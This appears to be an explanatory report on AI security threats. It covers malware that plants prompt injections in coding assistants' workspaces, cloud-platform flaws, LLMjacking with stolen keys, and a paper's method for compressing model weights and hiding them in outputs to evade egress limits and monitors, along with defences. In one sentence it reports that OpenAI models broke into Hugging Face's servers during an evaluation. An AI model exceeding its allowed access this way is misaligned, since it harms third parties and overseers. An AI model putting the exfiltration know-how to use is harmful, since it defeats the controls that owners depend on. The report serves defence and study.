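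The group's newer malware, DUSTMAKER, targets AI tools more directly. Google told The Hacker News that TeamPCP had used it since April and that it was designed for build pipelines. It can take tokens from the memory of machines that build software on GitHub, which lets the group publish altered packages that pass automated trust checks. It also hides files in coding assistants' workspace folders, where a developer is unlikely to notice them. It avoids detection partly through prompt injection, planting text that an AI tool will treat as an instruction. Google expects imitators, partly because the malware's code is now public.

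TeamPCP altered LiteLLM before customers installed it, whereas the attackers in Microsoft's case broke into a gateway that was already running. Companies that installed every update immediately could have picked up TeamPCP's version on 24 March. Delaying updates avoided that version but risked leaving published flaws open for longer.

### Flaws in the cloud platform

Attackers can steal a model through a flaw in the cloud platform even if the customer guards its keys, patches its gateway and checks its packages. *ModeLeak* (Unit 42, November 2024) describes two flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for training and running models. Unit 42 is the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

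One flaw in Vertex AI involved custom jobs, which run a customer's own code while tuning a model. According to SC Media, the platform ran these jobs with the permissions of a "service agent", an identity with broad access that it uses for its own work. Someone with permission to start a job could therefore do much more than their own account allowed. The Hacker News (2024) quotes the researchers as saying they gained access to "all data services in the project".

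The other flaw involved a poisoned model. Some model files can carry code as well as weights, and loading the file may run that code. In Unit 42's scenario, an attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public repository and an employee unknowingly deploys it. The model then copies out the other fine-tuned models in the company's project, including adapters. If a researcher at the hospital had tried out such a model, the attacker could have stolen the adapter trained on patient notes. Google fixed both flaws.

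The ModeLeak flaws exposed models within one customer's project. Flaws that let one customer attack another can be more serious, because the victim need not make any mistake. Wiz, a cloud security company, found several in 2024. Its researchers uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face, a site where people share and run models, and used it to get into the site's shared infrastructure. On Replicate, which also runs models for customers, they found a way to interfere with other customers' requests and results. On SAP's AI Core platform, they used an ordinary customer's ability to run training jobs to gain administrator rights over the shared system. All three companies fixed the flaws after Wiz reported them.

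In 2026, Unit 42 reported that an AI agent running on Vertex AI could extract the credentials of the service agent behind it, according to VPNCentral's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path*. The cause, as with custom jobs two years earlier, was broad default permissions. Unit 42 warned that an attacker could use such an agent to compromise a customer's entire Google Cloud environment. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also recommends that customers give each agent its own identity, whose access they can grant or deny.

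Unit 42 also found a flaw that let an outsider interfere with another customer's models. VPNCentral's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack* describes how Google's software development kit for Vertex AI uploaded models to storage buckets with predictable names, without checking who owned the bucket. An attacker with no access to the victim's project could hijack an upload and substitute a poisoned model. The attacker would presumably also have received the original model, including its weights. Google released the permanent fix on 15 April 2026.

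All of these were demonstrations by researchers who worked with the affected companies. Real intrusions into model platforms also happen, though not always by spies or criminals. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's servers during an evaluation, according to Fortune (2026).

### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Intruders can get into an AI company's systems without reaching its models. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup only months old, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Neither the suppliers nor the specific flaws are public.

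Cathedral wrote in a draft report that its agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Some of the messages discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirms the intrusion but disputes its severity. The company says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of systems, which held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic says the researchers did not access users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

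The two companies also disagree about how Cathedral behaved under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all of its testing, and of overstating what the findings mean for national security. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice by keeping its access to data to the absolute minimum.

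Anthropic says Cathedral had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's software directly. If so, the 12 hours cover only the successful phase, as Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out. This also suggests that Anthropic's own software was harder to break into than the products it bought from others.

Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI-driven security and works for at least three US federal agencies, while Anthropic needs its customers' trust. But there is no sign that they disagree about the weights, which Cathedral doesn't include in its published list of what its agents reached. The omission doesn't prove that the weights were out of reach, because if Cathedral did keep its access to a minimum, its agents may have stopped before finding out how much they could reach.

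To steal the weights, an intruder in a human resources system would still have to find where Anthropic stores them, obtain an identity with permission to read them, and move very large files out without anyone stopping the transfer. Know-how may be much easier to reach, since an intruder can read chat messages and meeting transcripts without access to the systems that hold the models. Yildirim also mentions a recent "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts, which might contain similar material.

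Outsiders can also reach a model without getting into its maker's business systems. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report that members of a private online forum had used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had offered to only about 40 companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*, they reportedly got in through a system for Anthropic's outside vendors, partly by using access that one member had through work for a contractor. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. If that is right, a contractor's login let the group use a restricted model, though it did not give them the weights. Cathedral's agents apparently never got such access.

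At a smaller company, an attacker who takes over an employee's account may need few further steps to reach the weights. If every researcher at a hospital can read the bucket that holds its drug-discovery model, an attacker can get the weights with one login stolen from an infected laptop.

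## Running a victim's models on stolen credentials

A thief with a working credential can immediately send requests to the victim's models and receive answers, and the cloud provider bills the victim. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking (LLM stands for large language model), after cryptojacking, in which criminals secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

Unlike someone who steals weights, an LLMjacker loses access to the model when the victim revokes the credential. LLMjacking overlaps with distillation only when someone uses a stolen account to collect the model's answers. Running one's own model on a victim's machines, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing, is not LLMjacking because it doesn't use the models the victim pays for.

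### From the first cases to a trade

Sysdig described the first cases in mid-2024. Attackers stole cloud credentials from systems they had broken into, then checked which language models the credentials let them access.

By December 2024, resale was organised enough that Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. In February 2025 it named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft says the group gathered customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into accounts with AI services, and altered what the services would produce. It says the group then resold the access with instructions for making forbidden material, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Buyers therefore got something that their own paid accounts would not have given them.

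A year later, researchers at Pillar Security recorded a campaign against exposed AI systems, which they called Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Their honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attackers) logged 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine. Pillar linked the campaign to three connected actors, who together found exposed systems, checked that they worked and sold access to them. The session count measures how actively criminals were searching for such systems, but not how many companies they stole from.

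### The May 2026 case

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes the stages of one attack from May 2026. The attacker, who was probably after money, had a long-term access key belonging to one of the victim's cloud identities. CrowdStrike doesn't name the cloud service, but the commands it lists are AWS and Amazon Bedrock commands.

The attacker first looked up which account the key belonged to. They then used a trial mode, which checks whether an action would be allowed without carrying it out, to test whether the key could create firewall rules and start virtual machines. Next they called a model and got error messages. According to one, the victim had not completed a use-case form, in which customers explain what they want the models for.

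To get past this, the attacker requested temporary credentials and attached a policy granting full administrator rights. They named the session to look like an ordinary login. CrowdStrike thinks they probably signed in to the cloud's administrative website. They submitted the form under the new session and could then use the models.

SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) describes this step as raising a compromised identity to administrator. CrowdStrike also writes of "elevated access", but adds that the temporary credentials had the same permissions as the compromised user. On AWS, a temporary session of this kind cannot exceed the permissions of the user who requests it, so the stolen key must have had very broad permissions from the start. The attacker probably gained a way into the website and a less suspicious name in the logs.

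With the form submitted, the attacker returned to the original identity and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second. Then the provider's throttling took effect, automatically limiting how fast the customer could send requests. CrowdStrike found only a small number of requests after that.

CrowdStrike thinks most of the requests came from the attacker's own customers. The requests and answers varied in length, and the requests went to many models in many regions, whereas a program that does one job tends to send similar requests to one or two models. The service also rejected some requests as invalid for a wide range of reasons, as one would expect if many people were using differently configured software.

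The attacker also sent some tiny requests, many only a single token long, mainly to one large model in one region. CrowdStrike reads these as health checks, which a seller would use to check that the service was still working. The evidence for resale is circumstantial because CrowdStrike doesn't identify a shop or a buyer, but few other uses would produce both patterns. Resale would also explain the sudden surge in requests, since a seller with existing customers could switch their traffic to a new account as soon as it worked.

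### What the two minutes might have cost

CrowdStrike doesn't put a price on the flood, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that all 200,000 requests succeeded, and that each contained 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words) and produced an answer of 500 tokens. The total would be 400 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model, in November 2025 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, the cost is:

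400 × $5 + 100 × $25 = $4,500

That is just over two cents a request. Newer models may be priced differently, which would change the estimate in proportion. The real bill was probably smaller, because the service rejected some requests and cheaper models may have answered others. The throttling probably saved the victim a great deal of money, since requests continuing at the same rate would have cost $135,000 an hour.

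### Losses and resale

Other victims have paid far more. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant in November, draws on cases Mandiant investigated that year. In some of them, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

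A company can be a victim even if it doesn't use AI. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports several incidents in which attackers switched on language-model services that the company had never activated. Nobody at such a company would be watching for model charges, because it had never had any before.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* that some attackers try to avoid notice by testing stolen keys with a request for a one-token answer, which costs almost nothing and is unlikely to set off an alert. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts inside the victim's cloud to get around its limits, while watching the billing page to track the victim's charges. Another, which Google calls UNC6993, got in through a badly configured key, tried to create more keys and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

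Google has started to see a division of labour between criminals who break in and those who sell the access, according to Muncaster (2026) in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Google calls the sellers' services "LLM Mixers". A mixer is a gateway much like the ones companies run for themselves, but it uses stolen keys. It passes customers' requests on through whichever victim's account is working.

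One mixer, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) gives a typical price of $100 to $250 for a legitimate equivalent, and adds that Jet Night posted outage notices on Telegram, as an ordinary software company would. According to Google, Jet Night shifted nearly $1 million in model costs to one victim. It would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each to take in that much. Unless it was very large, it probably earned much less from the stolen access than the victim was charged.

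Google also reports more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Antipov and Duggan connect these requests to Jet Night and the bill of almost $1 million. If the requests produced the whole bill, each cost about $2, roughly 90 times the estimate for the May case. Coding assistants can send a lot of code with every request, which might explain part of the difference. But at the Opus 4.5 prices, $2 would pay for 300,000 tokens of input and 20,000 of output, which is implausibly high for an average request. And if one victim had lost $1 million in eight hours, Google would hardly have chosen $100,000 in a day as its example of a large loss. The bill more likely built up over a longer period.

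These sums also don't all measure the same kind of loss. Thieves used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits. METR didn't lose that amount in cash, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A much smaller loss can do more harm to a small company. A team of three developers in Mexico usually paid $180 a month for Google's AI services. After someone apparently stole their key, Google billed them $82,000 for two days' use, according to Maruccia in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The developers say Google had not agreed to reduce the bill.

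Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on. That may well be right, but victims' bills are weak evidence for it, because criminals choosing between the two care about their own income. CrowdStrike describes a cryptojacker who mined about $41,000 worth of Monero on one American technology company's machines. No comparable figure exists for what a mixer earns from one victim.

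Prices on criminal marketplaces are better evidence of demand. In September, Google reported that the average price of stolen AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026, according to Mitchell. These included accounts for Gemini, Claude and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin. Google says demand has risen sharply, but the average could also rise if sellers offered a larger share of expensive accounts, so the price of any particular account may not have doubled.

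Google's September report also describes an attacker who entered a company's cloud in April 2026 using an exposed access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site. According to Mitchell, they switched on the cloud's AI services and installed software for reaching models. They also started virtual machines and asked for a higher quota of graphics chips, which people use to run their own models. SiliconANGLE reports that they obtained machines with powerful chips at the victim's expense. The attacker could therefore use hosted models on the victim's account and run other models on its machines. If the company had only revoked access to the hosted models, the machines would have kept running.

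### How common it is

Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. Duggan, who runs a small security company, points out that Google gives no number of incidents and no total loss. Google's figures come from large cases it chose to present, so they are weak evidence about the typical case.

CrowdStrike's figures cover more activity but are easy to misread. The company classifies attacks using ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques involving AI run by the American non-profit MITRE. Between July 2025 and June 2026, techniques for gaining access to an AI model made up 16% of all the ATLAS techniques that CrowdStrike observed. That total includes cases in which attackers only used AI as a tool, for example to write malicious commands. A single intrusion can also involve several techniques, so 16% is not the share of cyberattacks, or even of attacks involving AI, that were attempts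 to use somebody's model.

The 16% doesn't measure LLMjacking either. CrowdStrike discusses LLMjacking mainly under another heading, "impact", which made up 8% of the techniques. The most common technique there was cost harvesting, which CrowdStrike defines as deliberately driving up a victim's AI costs to cause financial harm. That definition fits resellers poorly, since most would presumably prefer the victim not to notice. CrowdStrike's examples under model access are attacks on AI server software, and in one the attacker only wanted to mine cryptocurrency.

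A burst of incidents in October 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine companies that disclosed security incidents that month, all of which offer platforms for building or running AI software. Three more companies were added later. Wiz, where Read and McCarthy work, says that attacks by AI agents on such platforms have led to large-scale LLMjacking. But not every incident on the list is a confirmed case, since Nvidia's Brev, one of the three additions, found no evidence of misuse. A platform of this kind may hold keys for many customers, so a single break-in could supply a mixer for some time.

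### When it is espionage

Most of these cases look like financially motivated crime. Google describes the groups it has seen that way, and CrowdStrike says the May attacker was likely after money too. A well-funded intelligence service also has little need to save on model fees, though it might want a stolen account for other reasons.

One advantage of stolen credentials is cover. When a spy uses a company's account to ask a model for help with malware, the provider sees the company's name on the request. There is some evidence that attackers use stolen accounts this way. According to Mitchell, the people behind distillation campaigns against Google's models hid their identity with compromised credentials, proxies and fraudulent accounts. Google has called such copying by private firms corporate espionage, so this is the closest thing to an observed case, though it doesn't show that a state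 was involved.

A spy who wanted cover would also use the models more sparingly than a reseller. A few dozen careful requests a day might add only a few dollars to a large company's bill, and nobody would investigate. Companies often discover LLMjacking because of the cost, so resellers are probably overrepresented among the known cases. The number of quiet users is unknown.

A stolen account could also give a spy access to models that are unavailable in the spy's country. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China. Duggan mentions a grey-market service for users there that installs the two companies' genuine coding tools and changes the settings to send requests through a relay. Duggan takes this from a news summary of research by the security company Symantec and treats it as unverified. If the report is correct, people in China will pay for a way around the restrictions,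 but most of them may be programmers who want a better coding assistant. A state group could plausibly use stolen accounts for the same purpose, but this is only a possibility.

The same applies to models that are not on general sale. Someone else's login can be enough to reach one, as a contractor's reportedly was for the forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview. The key stolen from METR might have interested a spy because METR tests advanced models. METR found no evidence that the thieves had accessed sensitive information.

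A stolen identity may be most valuable to a spy for what it can read besides the model. Calling a hosted model doesn't reveal what other people have asked it, but companies may save prompts and answers in their own storage, and many connect their models to collections of internal documents. A spy who stole the key behind the hypothetical hospital's letter software would learn nothing about the patients if the key could only call the model, but would get the patient details in the saved prompts if it could read those too.

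The Hacker News reports that in the cases Google describes, LLMjackers copied private code, searched access logs and databases, and took passwords and keys from the systems where companies store them. They were looking for more credentials. Someone collecting intelligence could have used the same access to read prompts and documents, but these intruders were not reported to have done so.

Intruders have also been able to reach stored AI conversations. Warp, one of the companies on Wiz's list, disclosed that a breach had exposed logs from AI agents, but that breach involved a break-in at a supplier rather than a customer's stolen model key. The mobile security company Quokka warned in February that attackers with a leaked key might reach prompts, generated content or connected cloud services, according to The Hacker News (2026), but it did not claim to have seen this happen.

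Spies could also use the resale trade in two ways. Whoever runs a mixer can probably read the requests that pass through it, including any confidential code or documents that customers paste in. An intelligence service could run a mixer to collect this material and let the subscriptions cover its costs. Alternatively, a spy could buy a subscription for about $60 a month and send requests to the model under a victim's name, mixed in with those of other customers. The criminals who stole the key would not need to know that the customer was a spy.

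## Theft of model weights

In the second quarter of 2026, attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless it paid a ransom. Mandiant investigated the case, and Google described it in September, according to Mitchell. Changing every password would have shut out an LLMjacker, but these attackers would still have had the research and the model.

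The threat to publish suggests that the thieves valued the model as a secret its owner would pay to protect. Such extortion doesn't require a buyer, chips to run the model, or any idea of what it does. The model's value is hard to judge because the thieves demanded payment for it and the drug research together, and the research may have worried the company more.

A second victim, a company that generates media with AI, lost source code, prompts, credentials, model scripts and "skills", which are packaged instructions for an AI agent to do a particular job. The attackers again used the material for extortion. Mitchell does not list weights among the stolen material. Model scripts are typically programs that prepare, train or run a model, so the thieves may have learned a lot about how the company worked without getting a model they could use.

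Coker reports several such operations in the same quarter, against technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical and media companies in North America and Europe. Coker lists models among the things stolen across all the cases combined, so only a few of the victims may have lost one.

### Other break-ins

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. It told customers that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

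Published accounts disagree about which break-in at Fireworks exposed the models. Claims Journal says it was the first, in which someone used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) says it was the second, on 24 October, when attackers reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, adds that the attackers ran an unauthorised workload on those machines.

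Fireworks suspects a financially motivated group of at least one of the attacks. According to KIberblick, the group resells stolen access to language models, so it may have come across the weights while looking for keys. How useful the "incomplete" weights are depends on what is missing. A model without some of its layers is usually useless, but a snapshot saved late in training can be nearly as good as the finished model.

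The best-known older break-in happened in October 2022 at NovelAI, a subscription service that writes stories and draws anime-style images. An intruder got into its GitHub account and other code repositories within days of the image generator's launch. The source code and image models were soon available for public download. NovelAI had built its image model from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, so hobbyists already had most of the software needed to run it. They were running the stolen model within days and later mixed its weights into their own models.

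### Leaks by authorised recipients

Two other well-known cases did not involve a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters (individual weights), to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous forum 4chan. That person presumably had Meta's approval or got the files from someone who did.

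In January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that it used fewer bits per weight to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark identifying the copy.

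Meta and Mistral had given out the leaked weights themselves, so better passwords would not have prevented either leak. A company that shares its weights can limit the number of recipients and mark each copy, but it has to trust everyone who receives one. If it keeps the weights to itself, the main risks are break-ins and insiders.

### Theft by states

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. As of February 2026, Google had not seen an advanced state-type group directly attack one. Coker writes that UNC6508, the group that searched researchers' email, specifically targets proprietary AI research. That could include weights, but Google has not reported that the group took any.

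Extortion and leaks are easier to count than espionage, because extortionists have to tell the victim what they took and leakers publish it. A spy can keep the theft secret, and copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

The known cases are still too few to make model theft a typical company's main worry. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in March, says that the most pressing challenges are rarely AI-specific attacks such as model theft. The healthcare extortion case came later, but a handful of cases in one quarter does not overturn that judgement.

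### How long a copy takes

The protection a model gets from its size depends on how long the file takes to transfer. Developers commonly store each parameter in 2 bytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is fast but available on many cloud servers, carries 1.25 gigabytes a second. Dividing the file's size by that speed gives the minimum time needed to steal it over such a connection.

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system in a given time, so the transfer takes longer. The last column assumes a limit of 1 terabyte a day, spread evenly over the day, and a thief who uses all of it.

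| Model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | Under a limit of 1 terabyte a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 0.2 billion parameters | 0.4 GB | A third of a second | 35 seconds |
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 13 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours 22 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | About 27 minutes | 2 days |

Without a limit, a security team would have almost no chance of stopping the theft of an enterprise model by hand. Even 27 minutes is little time to notice an alarm, understand it and cut a connection. Real transfers are often slower, since the storage service or the thief's connection may be too slow, but a thief who needs ten times as long still gets the 8-billion-parameter model in just over two minutes.

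The limit gives defenders two days to notice the theft of the largest model but helps much less with the others. Each of the others is smaller than a terabyte, so if the limit is a daily allowance that a thief can use up as fast as the connection permits, it doesn't slow the theft of these models at all.

A company could set a lower limit, but protecting a small model requires a very low one. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's drug-discovery model has 1 billion parameters and takes up 2 gigabytes. Making its theft last a month would require a limit of 67 megabytes a day, which a researcher could exceed by sending a few presentations.

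Such a limit is more realistic on a machine that only runs the model. If the machine returns 100,000 predictions a day and each is 100 bytes, it needs to send only 10 megabytes a day. At that rate, sending 2 gigabytes would take 200 days. But the hospital also keeps the model in a storage bucket, from which researchers expect to download whole files, and a thief with access to the bucket would have no reason to attack the restricted machine.

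Egress limits therefore suit frontier developers better than most enterprises. Anthropic announced such controls in May 2025, along with other protections for its model Claude Opus 4. The egress controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold the weights and let security systems block suspicious traffic. Anthropic called them preliminary, but expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an attacker would struggle to remove the weights before detection, even after seriously compromising its systems. It did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. The security standard Anthropic was applying was also not designed to stop every attack by a state that singled out the company.

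### Compressing a model to steal it

A thief can weaken an egress limit by shrinking the model before sending it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined how much compression could weaken such limits.

In one scenario, an attacker has already broken into a server that answers users' requests and can read the unencrypted weights, but can't physically remove a disk. The defender limits outgoing traffic to what users need and checks that it looks like normal answers. The attacker therefore hides pieces of the model inside those answers, a technique called steganography, and collects them through fake user accounts. The owner may discover the theft on any given day, and the attack fails if that happens before the last piece has left.

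Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but the compressed models still have to work well and fast. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it once. Brown and colleagues split the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical patterns. They then applied the same technique to the remaining errors. Finally, they rebuilt an approximate model from the patterns and trained it further to recover lost performance.

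They tested this on two small open models from the Qwen2 family, measuring quality with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The original models use 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Approximate compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
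| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair used 1 billion tokens, about 0.014% of Qwen2's original training data. When they trained random weights the same way, the resulting model scored 25.6, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed weights.

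The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.52 bits. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, which may explain part of the difference. At 3.01 bits, the new method had no advantage over an existing compression method called AQLM, which scored 65.6.

The paper's 160-fold compression figure comes from Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. Brown and colleagues found that its compressed weights stayed close to the originals on average even at 0.1 bits per parameter. They did not run full evaluations of the compressed model, and a small average error in the weights doesn't guarantee good answers. They argue that larger models may be easier to compress, which would make frontier models easier to steal, but of the only two models they fully evaluated, the larger was harder to compress. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge, so a model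 damaged by compression might score well on it and still fail at long programming tasks, which could be what the thief wanted it for.

### How compression changes the theft

Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft with a simple formula:

days = (model size × fraction left after compression) ÷ (daily output per user × fake accounts × share of output that carries hidden data)

They apply the formula to a model about the size of GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 terabytes. In their example, the attacker controls 200,000 of the model's 100 million daily users and hides data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Compression shrinks the model 32-fold. With these values, the formula gives the following times.

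| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper's headline claim, that compression cuts the theft from months to days, matches the second row. The 32-fold compression in that row leaves half a bit per parameter, which is slightly more compressed than the small Qwen2 model was when it had lost 8 points. With 14-fold compression, the theft would take about eight and a half days.

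The type of output affects the speed of theft even more than compression does. Adding one image a day to each user's text makes the theft 51 times faster. A provider that generates images, voice or video could therefore gain a lot by doing so on separate machines, as Brown and colleagues suggest, with only a narrow connection to the servers that hold the language model's weights.

Compression also matters more when the defender is alert. The paper assumes a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which is so low that the attacker in the second row would succeed 89% of the time even without compression. If the daily chance of detection were 5%, compression would raise the chance of success from 0.2% to 83%. Nobody knows the true daily chance, and the formula treats it as fixed, although a thief using 200,000 accounts would presumably be easier to notice than one using 200. The formula also leaves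 out the computation needed to compress the model on the victim's servers, which might expose the thief too.

A thief who can simply download a model needs none of this. Under the limit of 1 terabyte a day, compressing the trillion-parameter model 14-fold would cut the time to steal it from two days to about three and a half hours. An 8-billion-parameter model, already quick to steal, would shrink to little more than a gigabyte.

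### Defences against hidden theft

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that change the weights. One trains the model so that its weights have fewer patterns that compression can use, but this made compression only 3–10% harder.

Another defence keeps rearranging the weights mathematically without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. An attacker can partly undo this. Brown and colleagues recovered one layer with little effort by inserting it into a smaller model and retraining the connections, but found it much harder to recover a whole model at once. The defence might therefore delay a thief, though nobody has shown by how much.

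They favour forensic watermarks, which record in the weights when and where a particular copy was running. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second on a single A100 chip, and the mark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark also does not prevent theft, and the owner needs the stolen weights to read this kind of mark. That would be possible after a leak like Mistral's, where the copy was public, but not if a spy agency kept the model on its own machines.

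The other approach is to check what leaves the server. Limiting the volume isn't enough for a popular service. In the paper's scenario, 100 million users receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly the size of the whole model. The provider can't block that text without shutting down the service, so it has to check whether the text is genuine model output.

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) proposed verifying inference to limit how much stolen weight data an attacker can hide in a model's outputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an attacker can hide data in the choices. If the provider fixes the random numbers in advance, a trusted second machine can rerun a sample of requests and check whether it gets the same answers. Small differences still occur because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the method estimates which differences are normal and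 flags the rest. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, they reported that the method left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity for hidden data, slowing the theft more than 200-fold, and wrongly flagged 0.01% of outputs.

Verification would slow Brown and colleagues' attacker by less than that, because they assume that hidden data takes up only a tenth of the output to begin with. It also works only if it runs on a machine the attacker hasn't compromised and the weights have no other way out. It would not have protected the healthcare company if the thieves had downloaded its model from storage. Rerunning requests also takes computing power, although the provider needs to check only a sample. Rinberg and colleagues tested models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, and a frontier provider would have to make the method work on much larger models spread over many chips.

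### Whether stolen weights are stolen capability

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief everything the model can do only if the thief has a complete copy, the hardware and software to run it, and a way to use it without the owner finding out. The model must also keep its value. A hospital's drug-discovery model meets these conditions differently than a frontier model does.

A complete copy of a frontier model is hard to get. The weights may be spread across many chips, and the thief also needs the architecture, which the developer may not have published. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. The commercial product also includes search tools, instructions and other software that aren't in the weights. The hospital's model may come in a single file that includes the architecture, but a rival might still get predictions it can't interpret if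 it lacks the program that converts molecules into numerical inputs or an explanation of what the scores mean. The material stolen from the media company could matter because scripts often contain such details.

A state or a large company could easily afford the hardware to run a stolen trillion-parameter model. Just holding the weights takes 25 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At Microsoft's price of $3.95 an hour per chip, they would cost about $99 an hour, or roughly $865,000 a year, and compression might reduce that. Those chips could serve a team of analysts, but a competitor that wanted to sell the model to millions of customers would need far more. An ordinary gaming computer could run the hospital's 2-gigabyte model.

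The LLaMA leak shows how quickly people can write the missing software. About a week after the download link appeared, a volunteer had released a program that ran the smallest version on a laptop. Meta had published the architecture and code, though, and thousands of people were free to help. A spy who stole a closed model would have only a small, secret team, and the design might be unfamiliar. Stolen know-how or a recruited engineer would help. The hospital probably used common open-source tools, so a thief would have little software to write before running its model.

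How long a stolen model stays valuable depends on what others can get legitimately. The leaked Mistral model impressed hobbyists in January 2024, but in April Meta released Llama 3, an open model of about the same size that generally performed better. A frontier model can lose its lead almost as fast. Some uses last longer, such as retraining the model, removing its safeguards, or studying it for weaknesses that its successors may share. A model that is good at finding software flaws also remains good at it after a better one appears, though defenders may have used the better one to fix those flaws.

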